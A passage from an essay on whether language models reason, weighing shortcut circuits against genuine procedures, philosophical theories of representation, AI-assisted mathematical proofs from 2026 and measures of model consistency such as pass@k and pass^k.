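Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was reacting to the alteration. To test this, they controlled its attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They altered one of the intermediate sums under three conditions:

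| Attention pattern | Next result matches the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model sets it freely | 21.1% |
| Copied from problems without an alteration | 73.3% |
| Copied from other problems with an alteration | 14.7% |

When the model used its attention pattern from ordinary problems, it followed the altered number most of the time. The third condition shows that copying a pattern from another problem doesn't produce this effect by itself. The model therefore probably depends on that step in ordinary use much more than the simple test suggested. The models in the Northeastern and Berkeley study may have reacted similarly. If so, fewer than 30% to 60% of their steps are really idle. Kang and colleagues studied only addition, which this model can partly do without writing anything down, so the effect may be larger or smaller on harder problems.

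Interventions can also make a component look more important than it is. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others showing that an edit to a model's activations can switch on a normally inactive pathway, which changes the output even though the edited component usually plays no part in producing it. This objection could apply to any experiment that edits activations, including the swap of Texas for California. It is least convincing against Othello-GPT, because such a pathway would have had to produce almost exactly the right set of legal moves for a thousand different edited boards.

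## Whether a causal role in the answer is enough

People who think language models reason often point out that training produced the structures found inside them because those structures helped the models get answers right, and that the answers change when researchers change the structures. Both points seem to hold for Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, for example.

But training also produces shortcuts, because they reduce errors on the training problems, and a model that relies on a shortcut gives the answers it does because of it. So we can't tell a shortcut from a reasoning procedure just by asking where it came from and whether it affects the answer.

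### Two circuits that agree in training

Suppose a network learns to pick the larger of two whole numbers. Every training pair consists of three-digit numbers with different first digits, such as 731 and 284. Imagine two circuits that the network could end up with:

- **Full comparison:** pick the number with more digits. If they have the same number of digits, compare the digits from left to right until two of them differ.
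- **First-digit comparison:** pick the number with the larger first digit, and guess if the first digits are equal.

The circuits give the same answer to every training pair. The table shows how often each would be right on pairs chosen at random.

| Pairs | Full comparison | First-digit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers with different first digits (the training pairs) | 100% | 100% |
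| Any two different three-digit numbers | 100% | 94% |
| One three-digit and one four-digit number | 100% | 50% |

Now suppose researchers give the network 731 and 284 and replace the activations that record the 7 with those for a 1. Either circuit would switch its answer to 284. This would show that the answer depends on the first digit. But since the result is equally likely with either circuit, by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change our confidence in one over the other.

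Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that a probe which seems to read Othello-GPT's board might really be working it out from a record of past moves. The experiment's successful edits rule out that possibility.

To tell the two circuits apart, researchers would have to put the network into a state that never occurred in training. They could set both first digits to 5 and then change one of the second digits, and only the circuit that does the full comparison would respond. Li and colleagues did something similar when they edited Othello-GPT's board into positions that no legal game could produce.

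So a causal role is not enough if it means only that the answer depends on the structure in some way. If researchers knew exactly how the answer depends on it, including in situations that training never covered, they would know which circuit the network had, but they would still have to decide whether what that circuit does counts as reasoning.

### Carrying information and using it

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with the word "representation". William Ramsey complained that researchers apply it to almost anything that lies between a network's input and its output. He wrote that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

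Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a more demanding definition. A state *R* inside a system represents a feature *z* if:

1. *R* carries information about *z*;
2. the system is able to use that information;
3. using it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surrounding conditions;
4. *R* is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

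The information in the first condition is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

*H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about *z*, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *R*. For example, if the network has received one of the 900 three-digit numbers, all equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Once we know the first digit, 100 possibilities remain, and the uncertainty falls to about 6.6 bits. A record of the first digit therefore carries about 3.2 bits of information about the number.

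Carrying information isn't enough, because almost everything carries information about something. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone who uses the map to find a street isn't using that information. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map isn't using its information about streets either.

Yetman acknowledges that the third condition doesn't always exclude shortcuts, although it looks like the one that should. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it often accepted a conclusion if all its words appeared in the premise. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule worked well on common test sets but failed on one designed to expose it.

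Whether BERT's behaviour was robust depends on the question. The rule worked reliably enough on the common test sets to count as robust if we want to explain BERT's success there, but its failures elsewhere matter much more if we want to know whether BERT understood language. The same goes for the first-digit comparison, which is perfectly reliable on pairs like those in training. So a shortcut can use representations, and finding them in a model doesn't refute the critics' fourth premise.

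It does refute a cruder claim, that language models only look up stored answers. Yetman cites an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of numerical colour codes and their names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. When Patel and Pavlick shifted all the pairings systematically, so that each was probably new to the model but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. A record of how colours relate to one another can explain that result, which stored pairings can't easily do.

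### Structure and ordinary reasoning

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The table applies the same conditions to the first-digit comparison.

| Condition | Does the first-digit comparison meet it? |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Yes |
| Those states affect what the system does | Yes |
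| Their effects follow patterns familiar from ordinary reasoning | For 731 and 284, but not for 1,203 and 987 |
| Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent | Partly, since the order of the first digits matches the order of the hundreds |
| A process of selection produced them | Yes, if training counts as selection |

The third condition comes closest to what people mean by reasoning. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite in support of it, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about various objects and asked whether each object counted as a mop, a pencil and so on. They varied what the object was made for, its physical structure and how someone used it. GPT-4 gave more weight to structure and use than to the maker's purpose, as people do. This suggests that it had some model of how these things are connected, though Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to draw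 that conclusion from its answers alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a system can meet these conditions to different degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They think the case for representation in language models is strong, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. In their view, the most serious reason to doubt that models have them may be instability, since a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.

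They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or perhaps the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply would make brittleness compatible with having beliefs, but it would also mean that one agent's success gives us less reason to expect the next to succeed.

The fourth condition is easy to meet by accident. A structural correspondence matches two sets of things so that relations within one are preserved in the other, as distances on a map match distances in a city. In BERT and similar models, for instance, words for similar colours produce similar activations. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such a match is not enough for representation, because almost any structure matches something.

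The match with colours could also be a coincidence, or the activations could match something else that resembles the colours, such as the way people use colour words in text. Williams argues that the match counts as a representation only if it explains why the system succeeds at some task. For example, a rat's brain has "place cells", each of which is most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest path. If such a model is right, the rat should navigate worse when the connections match the surroundings less well.

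Researchers could test language models similarly by gradually distorting an internal structure and checking whether performance falls as the distortion grows. But the first-digit comparison would pass this test on its training pairs, which it gets right because the number with the larger first digit is also the larger number. It fails on 1,203 and 987 because the larger number has the smaller first digit.

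### What the frog gets wrong

Other theories define a thing's function by its history. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that something has the function of producing an effect if it produces that effect and exists because it does. These two conditions are close to the two facts that people cite about structures in language models, but they turned out to be too broad. Suppose a hose leaks gas that poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it. The leak continues because of its effect, but nobody thinks its function is to poison people.

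Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) narrows the definition with two requirements. First, a process such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival must have stabilised the behaviour because of its outcome. Second, the outcome must be robust, meaning the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different external conditions.

Of these processes, learning from feedback is the closest to the training of language models. Shea describes an example from Fred Dretske in which an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light means a peanut is on that side. For Dretske, the animal's new internal state represents the peanut because the peanut explains why the habit formed.

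If training works in the same way, the first-digit comparison has the function of picking the larger number, because training reinforced that outcome. It fails at this when it picks 987 over 1,203. The training history therefore lets us call that answer a mistake, but it doesn't distinguish the two circuits, because the full comparison would have the same function.

The robustness requirement does more to separate them, depending on what counts as a different input. Shea gives the example of a mechanism that detects a temperature of 20°C. It may also respond at 19.5°C and 20.5°C, but these count as the same kind of input. A rise in light levels would be a different kind. By this standard, a model that solves a word problem again with slightly different numbers has shown very little robustness.

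Success in many conditions isn't enough either, if the system doesn't adjust to them. A ball that shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from any starting point, but its behaviour doesn't depend on where it is. Similarly, a model that answers "yes" to nearly every logic problem will be right on nearly all the problems whose answer is "yes", however varied they are.

A representation can sometimes be incorrect. Frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually flies, but they also snap at pellets. Shea allows that even an automatic response like this can have a function if it meets the two requirements. On Ruth Millikan's theory, from which Shea's account partly derives, the frog's internal state represents food, because food is what made snapping useful to its ancestors. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the representation is false, but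 the error doesn't show that the frog has no representation. In a reply to critics, Shea calls the possibility of misrepresentation characteristic of content and says that misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong later, often in behaviour.

So when a model fails on a problem unlike those in its training, it may still have represented the problem, but incorrectly. But the frog example also shows that it can be hard to say what an internal state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that, in a similar case, a toad's internal state represents only a small, dark, moving object. If the same is true of the frog, it represents the pellet accurately and its mistake is eating the pellet.

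The first-digit comparison has the same ambiguity. Its internal state might represent "this number is larger", which is false of 987, or "this number starts with a larger digit", which is true. The two always went together in training, so we can't tell from the training history alone which one the state represents. In any case, few people would say that a frog reasons about flies. A representation can trigger a fixed response, so showing that errors are compatible with representation doesn't show that they are compatible with reasoning.

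### "It only learned to predict text"

Critics can make the opposite mistake of inferring from how a model was trained that it can't be reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a careful version of the worry, which concerns meaning. Even when models encode regularities of the world, they have learned them by predicting text, not by acting in the world, taking part in social life or trying to find out what is true. This difference is decisive according to "externalist" theories, on which meaning depends on a speaker's relations to the outside world.

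The simplest form of the argument about reasoning is that prediction already explains everything a model does, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from reasoning, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better of the two.

Explaining a model's answer as next-word prediction often doesn't conflict with explaining it as reasoning. We can explain why someone opened an umbrella by describing their neurons or by saying that they thought it was raining, and most people see no conflict. Similarly, a model could use logic to predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Ruling this out because the model was trained to predict the next word would be the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner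 warn against.

Sometimes the explanations do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues think this happens with a model's reports of conscious experience, because training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains the reports completely. "The network compared only the first digits" also competes with "the network compared the whole numbers". So the critics' third premise, that surface correlations explain the models' successes, is a better argument than an appeal to next-token training. It specifies a particular procedure, and researchers can check whether the model makes the errors that procedure would produce.

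If we suppose that a model has a certain ability, we can predict that it will succeed at other tasks that need the same ability. The critics' explanation, "It was trained to predict text", fits any output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. Critics can say that their explanation is simpler because it doesn't need to mention reasoning, but simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good.

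A critic might answer that the training explanation does predict that models will be brittle. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model uses superficial patterns, which a model trained on text may or may not do. They are right that training on text does not by itself imply brittleness, but a detailed description of the training data can give grounds for expecting it. Anyone who knew that our imaginary network had seen only pairs of three-digit numbers with different first digits would have good reason to expect mistakes on other pairs.

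### When the history itself is the objection

Some critics make the stronger claim that models have the wrong kind of history to understand anything, however well they perform. Grzankowski and colleagues take an example from Emily Bender and others, who argued that models can't represent a reader's state of mind because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Critics have to show that models lack such representations, which is difficult because models may learn a good deal about what people think from text and from human ratings of their answers. Critics also have to show that understanding requires this kind of history, and cognitive science hasn't settled what understanding requires.

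Theories like Millikan's offer a more principled way to make the case. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that pretraining selects for activations that represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. The paper also argues that understanding doesn't require representations directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models can't understand anything.

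Goldstein and Levinstein disagree about pretraining, arguing that keeping track of the world can be a good way to predict text, and that training will favour it when it is. For example, a grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. They cite work by Shai and others, who trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks saw only the sequences, but their activations came to represent how likely each hidden state was. This shows that training on prediction can produce representations of the process that generated the data, at least when that process is simple enough to describe mathematically.

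The objection also applies less well to models trained on more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language and records of movement. Training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. Reasoning models are another exception, since reinforcement learning often rewards them for correct answers, even when the text leading to those answers is unlikely.

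The swampman thought experiment raises a doubt about any argument from history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person. On Millikan's theory, the copy has no mental representations because it has no evolutionary history, even though it would behave just like the original. Shea doesn't think our intuitions about the case refute the theory, but thinks anyone who relies on history has to explain why it should matter.

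Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. If reasoning requires the right history, the trained model might reason while the random one does not, even though both would solve the same problems in the same way. Someone could accept that, but then we could not infer anything about which problems a system can solve from whether it reasons, and history could not be what makes one system more brittle than another.

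### Acting on the reasons one gives

A juror might hear overwhelming evidence that a defendant is guilty but vote to convict only because she dislikes his face. Her verdict is right and she could give good reasons for it, but those reasons aren't why she reached it. Philosophers call the missing link between the reasons and the verdict the basing relation.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models lack this link. On this account, understanding requires a coherent explanation that matches the real causes, and actions that follow from that explanation. The evidence comes from two tasks. In one, a model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network.

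| Task | Actions that worked | Explanations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

If the two rates cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the compiler changes worked even though the explanation was wrong. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a change meant to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the other task, the model correctly identified why a training run had become unstable, but its fix increased the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

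These results show that a good explanation can occur without a successful action, and vice versa. They don't show that the actions weren't based on the explanations. A doctor may choose a treatment because of a false theory, and it may work for some other reason, but she still acted on the theory. A mechanic may diagnose a fault correctly and then try a repair that fails, but the repair was still based on the diagnosis.

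To test for basing, researchers have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes. The experiments that altered models' written steps did this, and the results varied by task. For example, GPT-4's written reasons seem to have mattered for multiplication but not for addition.

Even when an answer depends on the stated reason, the reason may be bad. A model that used the first-digit comparison could write "7 is more than 2, so 731 is larger" and answer on that basis. But people sometimes act well without being able to say why. Chacón Sartori mentions the chess grandmaster who sees the right move before calculating, and classes this as tacit expertise, which falls short of full understanding. If we still credit the grandmaster with some competence, we can't deny a model all competence just because its explanation is wrong or missing.

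### Why researchers need behaviour as well

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence can also be ambiguous in ways that only behaviour can resolve. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says, so a probe that found "the client is innocent" in her brain might not distinguish them. To find out which state she was in, we would have to change the situation, for instance by asking whether she would lend him money.

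Probes used to find shortcuts can also pick up the wrong feature. Yetman describes probes that used the activations of one of Meta's LLaMA models to distinguish true statements from false ones, with 72% to 97% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements, their accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably relied on a shortcut themselves, having learned something that correlated with truth in the original examples.

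Friedman and Duede take another example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied how they respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt. Using these narrower signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who tested our imaginary network only on three-digit pairs with different first digits would have no reason to look for a difference between the two circuits. If they also tested it on 1,203 and 987 and got a wrong answer, they would know where to look.

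But behaviour isn't enough by itself either. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner phones to ask her to pick up their children from school on her way home. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn".

Friedman and Duede think that researchers should start from behaviour in varied settings and that work on internal mechanisms may not even be the largest part of the answer. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. But the critics' fourth premise is about what is inside the model, and behaviour can only narrow down the procedures the model might use. Researchers need to intervene on its internals to establish which one it does use.

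### What would be enough

The accounts differ in what they add to a causal role, and a shortcut can satisfy several of them.

| Account | What a system needs | Could a shortcut qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Yetman | Information that the system uses to behave robustly | Yes, in settings where the shortcut works |
| Williams | A match with what it represents that explains the system's success | Yes, while the match lasts |
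| Shea | An outcome that feedback has stabilised and that the system reaches from different inputs in different conditions | Only if the shortcut works for sufficiently different inputs |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Five conditions, each of which can hold to some degree | Partly |
| Chacón Sartori | A coherent and correct explanation on which the action depends | Not if the explanation is wrong about why the action works |

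The first four are accounts of representation, and the last is an account of understanding. A system could satisfy all of them and still not reason by a stricter definition. Paul Boghossian's standard requires a model to take its premises to justify its conclusion. A model either does this or doesn't, and answering a wider range of questions correctly wouldn't make up for not doing it. A definition that requires a particular history is also either met or not met.

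If reasoning means using a procedure that works whatever the content, the answer depends on the range of problems. No physical system has an unlimited range. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't handle nine-digit numbers, but we still say it adds. Within its limits, it uses every digit that affects the sum. The first-digit comparison fails even on 512 and 538, which have no more digits than the training numbers, because it ignores a digit that decides the answer. So we need to know both how wide a procedure's range is and whether it uses everything that determines the right answer within that range.

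Many of the mechanisms researchers have found in language models, such as the "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, lie between these two cases. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases a model may have representations that are extremely complex and sensitive to context.

The fourth premise is therefore true of some structures and some problems. The first-digit comparison causes the network's answers, and it is enough for comparing 731 and 284 but not whole numbers in general. To apply the premise to a language model's success on a hard problem, critics would need to say which procedure produced the answer and which relevant part of the problem it left out. Defenders would need to show that the procedure took that part into account and that changing that part would have changed the answer.

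## What recent successes and remaining errors show

The models that produced the major mathematical proofs of 2026 are closed, so outside researchers can't trace the procedures the models used. But they can rule out recall for any proof that didn't exist when the model was trained.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

The unit distance problem asks for the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among *n* points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives an example with nine dots and a unit of one inch, in which a row has eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid has twelve. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, at most as n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

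In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The best earlier arrangements were based on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries put more pairs of points a unit apart. It used existing theorems from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

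OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, and the model wrote the proof. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics or added software to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, though not a definitive one, since people improved on it substantially within weeks.

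The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of *k* values. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast program to find one.

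OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that a program can detect errors by reading only a small part of it. Moshkovitz also found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI model. The proof checker Lean had certified the proof, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood it yet.

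The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* above 2 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate for the primes up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge published a proof he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, which extended a method that had already worked on an analogous problem. Claude proposed many of the later steps, some in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Because the proof was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone than the unit distance proof is of what OpenAI's model could do alone.

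Nobody could have checked this proof by reading it, because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it meets four conditions:

1. The formal statement in Lean's mathematical library correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools confirmed this.
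4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume what it was supposed to show.

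### How new a problem has to be

The models had already encountered the problems in training, since people have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. The training data could not contain these proofs, but it did contain much of the mathematics they rely on, so a critic can say that the models only applied familiar techniques.

According to an essay for the Mathematical Association of America, the model that produced the unit distance proof worked with ideas that mathematicians had already explored, but it assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The essay adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted by OpenAI, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

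These two assessments are compatible. Number theorists knew the tools well but were surprised that the tools had anything to do with distances between dots. Suppose a proof applies five techniques in order, each chosen from a list of 1,000. There are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences, and almost none of them produce a proof. A model may have read about every technique on the list, but it still has to find a sequence that works.

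Critics have often required much less than this for a problem to count as new. Zhao and colleagues counted a problem as outside the training distribution if it combined two familiar letter operations in a way the model had not seen, and they took failure on such problems as evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage. By the same standard, OpenAI's model solved a problem outside its training distribution, since the problem was about dots but required deep theorems about number systems.

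The unit distance problem also resembles the altered riddles in that the most familiar answer was wrong. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture, so a model that followed the most common association in its training data would have tried to prove it and failed. This is good evidence that surface correlations don't explain this success, contrary to premise 3.

If Moshkovitz is right about the code, the Unique Games proof is an even better example, because the model invented one of the tools as well as finding a use for it. But she was giving her first impression of a very obscure paper, and the code may be closer to known ones than it looked. People were also making progress on related questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI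 proof.

A critic can always reply that a proof was familiar in some way that nobody has noticed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement once it has happened and then name another that would change their minds. If "familiar" just means "whatever the model got right", the critics' claim that models succeed only on familiar problems would be true even of a perfect reasoner, so no result could change our confidence in it.

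Critics can test the claim if they measure familiarity separately from success. Fascendini and colleagues did this by checking how much of each riddle a model could recite. In mathematics, critics could choose specific problems, search the literature for similar proofs, and publish their predictions before a model attempts the problems.

Naming problems in advance would also address a weakness in the defenders' evidence. OpenAI released 372 results at once, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many problems the models failed to solve. Perhaps we hear mainly about problems that happen to suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the Riemann hypothesis wasn't singled out only after it turned out to be easy. For decades, people had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously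 advanced AI.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati uses the hypothesis of approximate retrieval to explain how a model could solve hard problems without working through them step by step. Under this hypothesis, a model trained on enough worked solutions can put together something that resembles them, and somebody can check whether it is right. He compares a chain of thought to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. He doubts that models describe real steps before they reach a solution, because the way developers train them makes this harder than guessing the solution.

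He also told Quanta Magazine that the best systems often work well because ordinary software guides them and checks their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean. When the magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck whether the unit distance proof had depended on such a tool, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean to reason.

The two views lead to different predictions:

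| Test | If models retrieve approximately | If models reason as people do |
|---|---|---|
| Problems unlike any worked example in the training data | Accuracy falls as the examples become less similar | Accuracy depends mainly on how hard the problem is |
| Longer versions of a puzzle whose method the model knows | Models fail beyond some length, and more examples move the limit | Models succeed if they have enough time and take enough care |
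| Written steps replaced with irrelevant text | Little harm, if the text still prompts the right continuation | Answers get worse on problems that need several steps |
| Long proofs written without a checker | Mostly plausible text with hidden gaps | Valid arguments, with occasional slips |

The evidence on the first three tests is mixed. Altering the written steps had large effects on some tasks and almost none on others, and the re-tests of Apple's puzzles did not include the models that Bubeck says have overcome the problem. The unit distance proof supports Bubeck on the last test, because mathematicians who read it found it correct. But it is a single proof, and OpenAI chose to publish it because it was correct.

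Bubeck also invited people to look at the model's chain of thought. OpenAI released only a summary of it, which two human experts rewrote with the help of Codex, another of the company's models. Readers can follow the argument in the summary, but they can't use it to test whether the model's own steps led to the answer or only helped it recall the answer.

The proofs rule out a narrow version of approximate retrieval, in which a model finds a stored solution to a similar problem and adapts the details. A broader version could still be true, in which the model retrieves each technique separately and joins them into a new argument. Kambhampati places the process closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, but there is less reason to do so the more a proof depends on choosing the techniques and making them fit together. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to measure how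 similar a problem is to the training data, and only the companies have that data.

### Easy questions asked more than once

Models that can prove theorems still make mistakes that look absurd. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, measures how often this happens, using 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

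The team started from mistakes people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds, so that no model could have seen them. They tried each question four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Each question also had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be shocking that a leading model would get it wrong.

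This filter lowers the scores, but it still lets through many questions that models nearly always answer correctly. If each of the 20 trial attempts had a 2% chance of being wrong, a question would still have a 33% chance of being included (1 − 0.98²⁰).

The results depend heavily on how one counts a success. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, and that its attempts are independent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

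pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 97% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 88.5%. A company could truthfully describe this model as almost perfect or as one that makes a mistake in more than one in ten sets of four attempts.

Kelly and colleagues applied both measures to whole families of questions. Family pass^4 requires a model to succeed consistently on repeated attempts at a question and on its close variants.

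| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts that were right (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Families with at least one success in four tries (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Families with consistent success (family pass^4) | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so the weakest models were far less consistent than the best.

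The share of the gap that chance could explain depends on how many correct answers consistency requires. If it requires four, random mistakes on 3% of attempts would produce a score of 88.5%, close to the actual average of 85.8%. If a model must get all four questions right on all four attempts, it needs sixteen correct answers, and the same error rate would produce a score of only 61% (0.97¹⁶). The actual average would then mean that the mistakes are concentrated in certain difficult families, while the models have no trouble with most families.

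The perfect family pass@4 suggests that the five best models have the abilities the exam tests but use them inconsistently, which would make their mistakes failures of performance rather than competence. But this measure also counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses among five plausible numbers of mugs has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴).

Visual questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with them than with questions about text and symbols. If the same proportion applies to a model that is right 97% of the time, fewer than one in a hundred of its attempts is a wrong answer to a non-visual question. People make careless mistakes too, and the team counted a question as easy if a majority of people could answer it.

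The inconsistency matters more to people who rely on the models. Someone who asks one question cares about pass@1, but pass^k is the better guide for a business that lets a model handle a chain of simple tasks, because a mistake in any of them could spoil the result.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker can turn a model that succeeds occasionally into a dependable source of proofs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a correct proof, that its attempts are independent, and that the checker accepts every correct proof and rejects every incorrect one. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one accepted proof is

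1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%.

The checker has replaced pass^k with pass@k as the measure that matters, because the failed attempts cost only computing time.

This works only if the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer. The table shows how likely an accepted answer is to be right when the model succeeds 5% of the time and the checker accepts all correct answers.

| Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
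|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |

Checking each step as the model writes it helps even more. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of writing a 10,000-step proof without an error. But if a checker catches each error immediately and the model tries that step again, it can finish a correct proof of that length with only about 100 retries.

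However, a checker can't supply a correct step that the model never proposes. Checking gives us reason to trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't explain how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. If the model had been producing proof-like text without any grasp of which steps might work, no realistic number of attempts would have been enough to find it.

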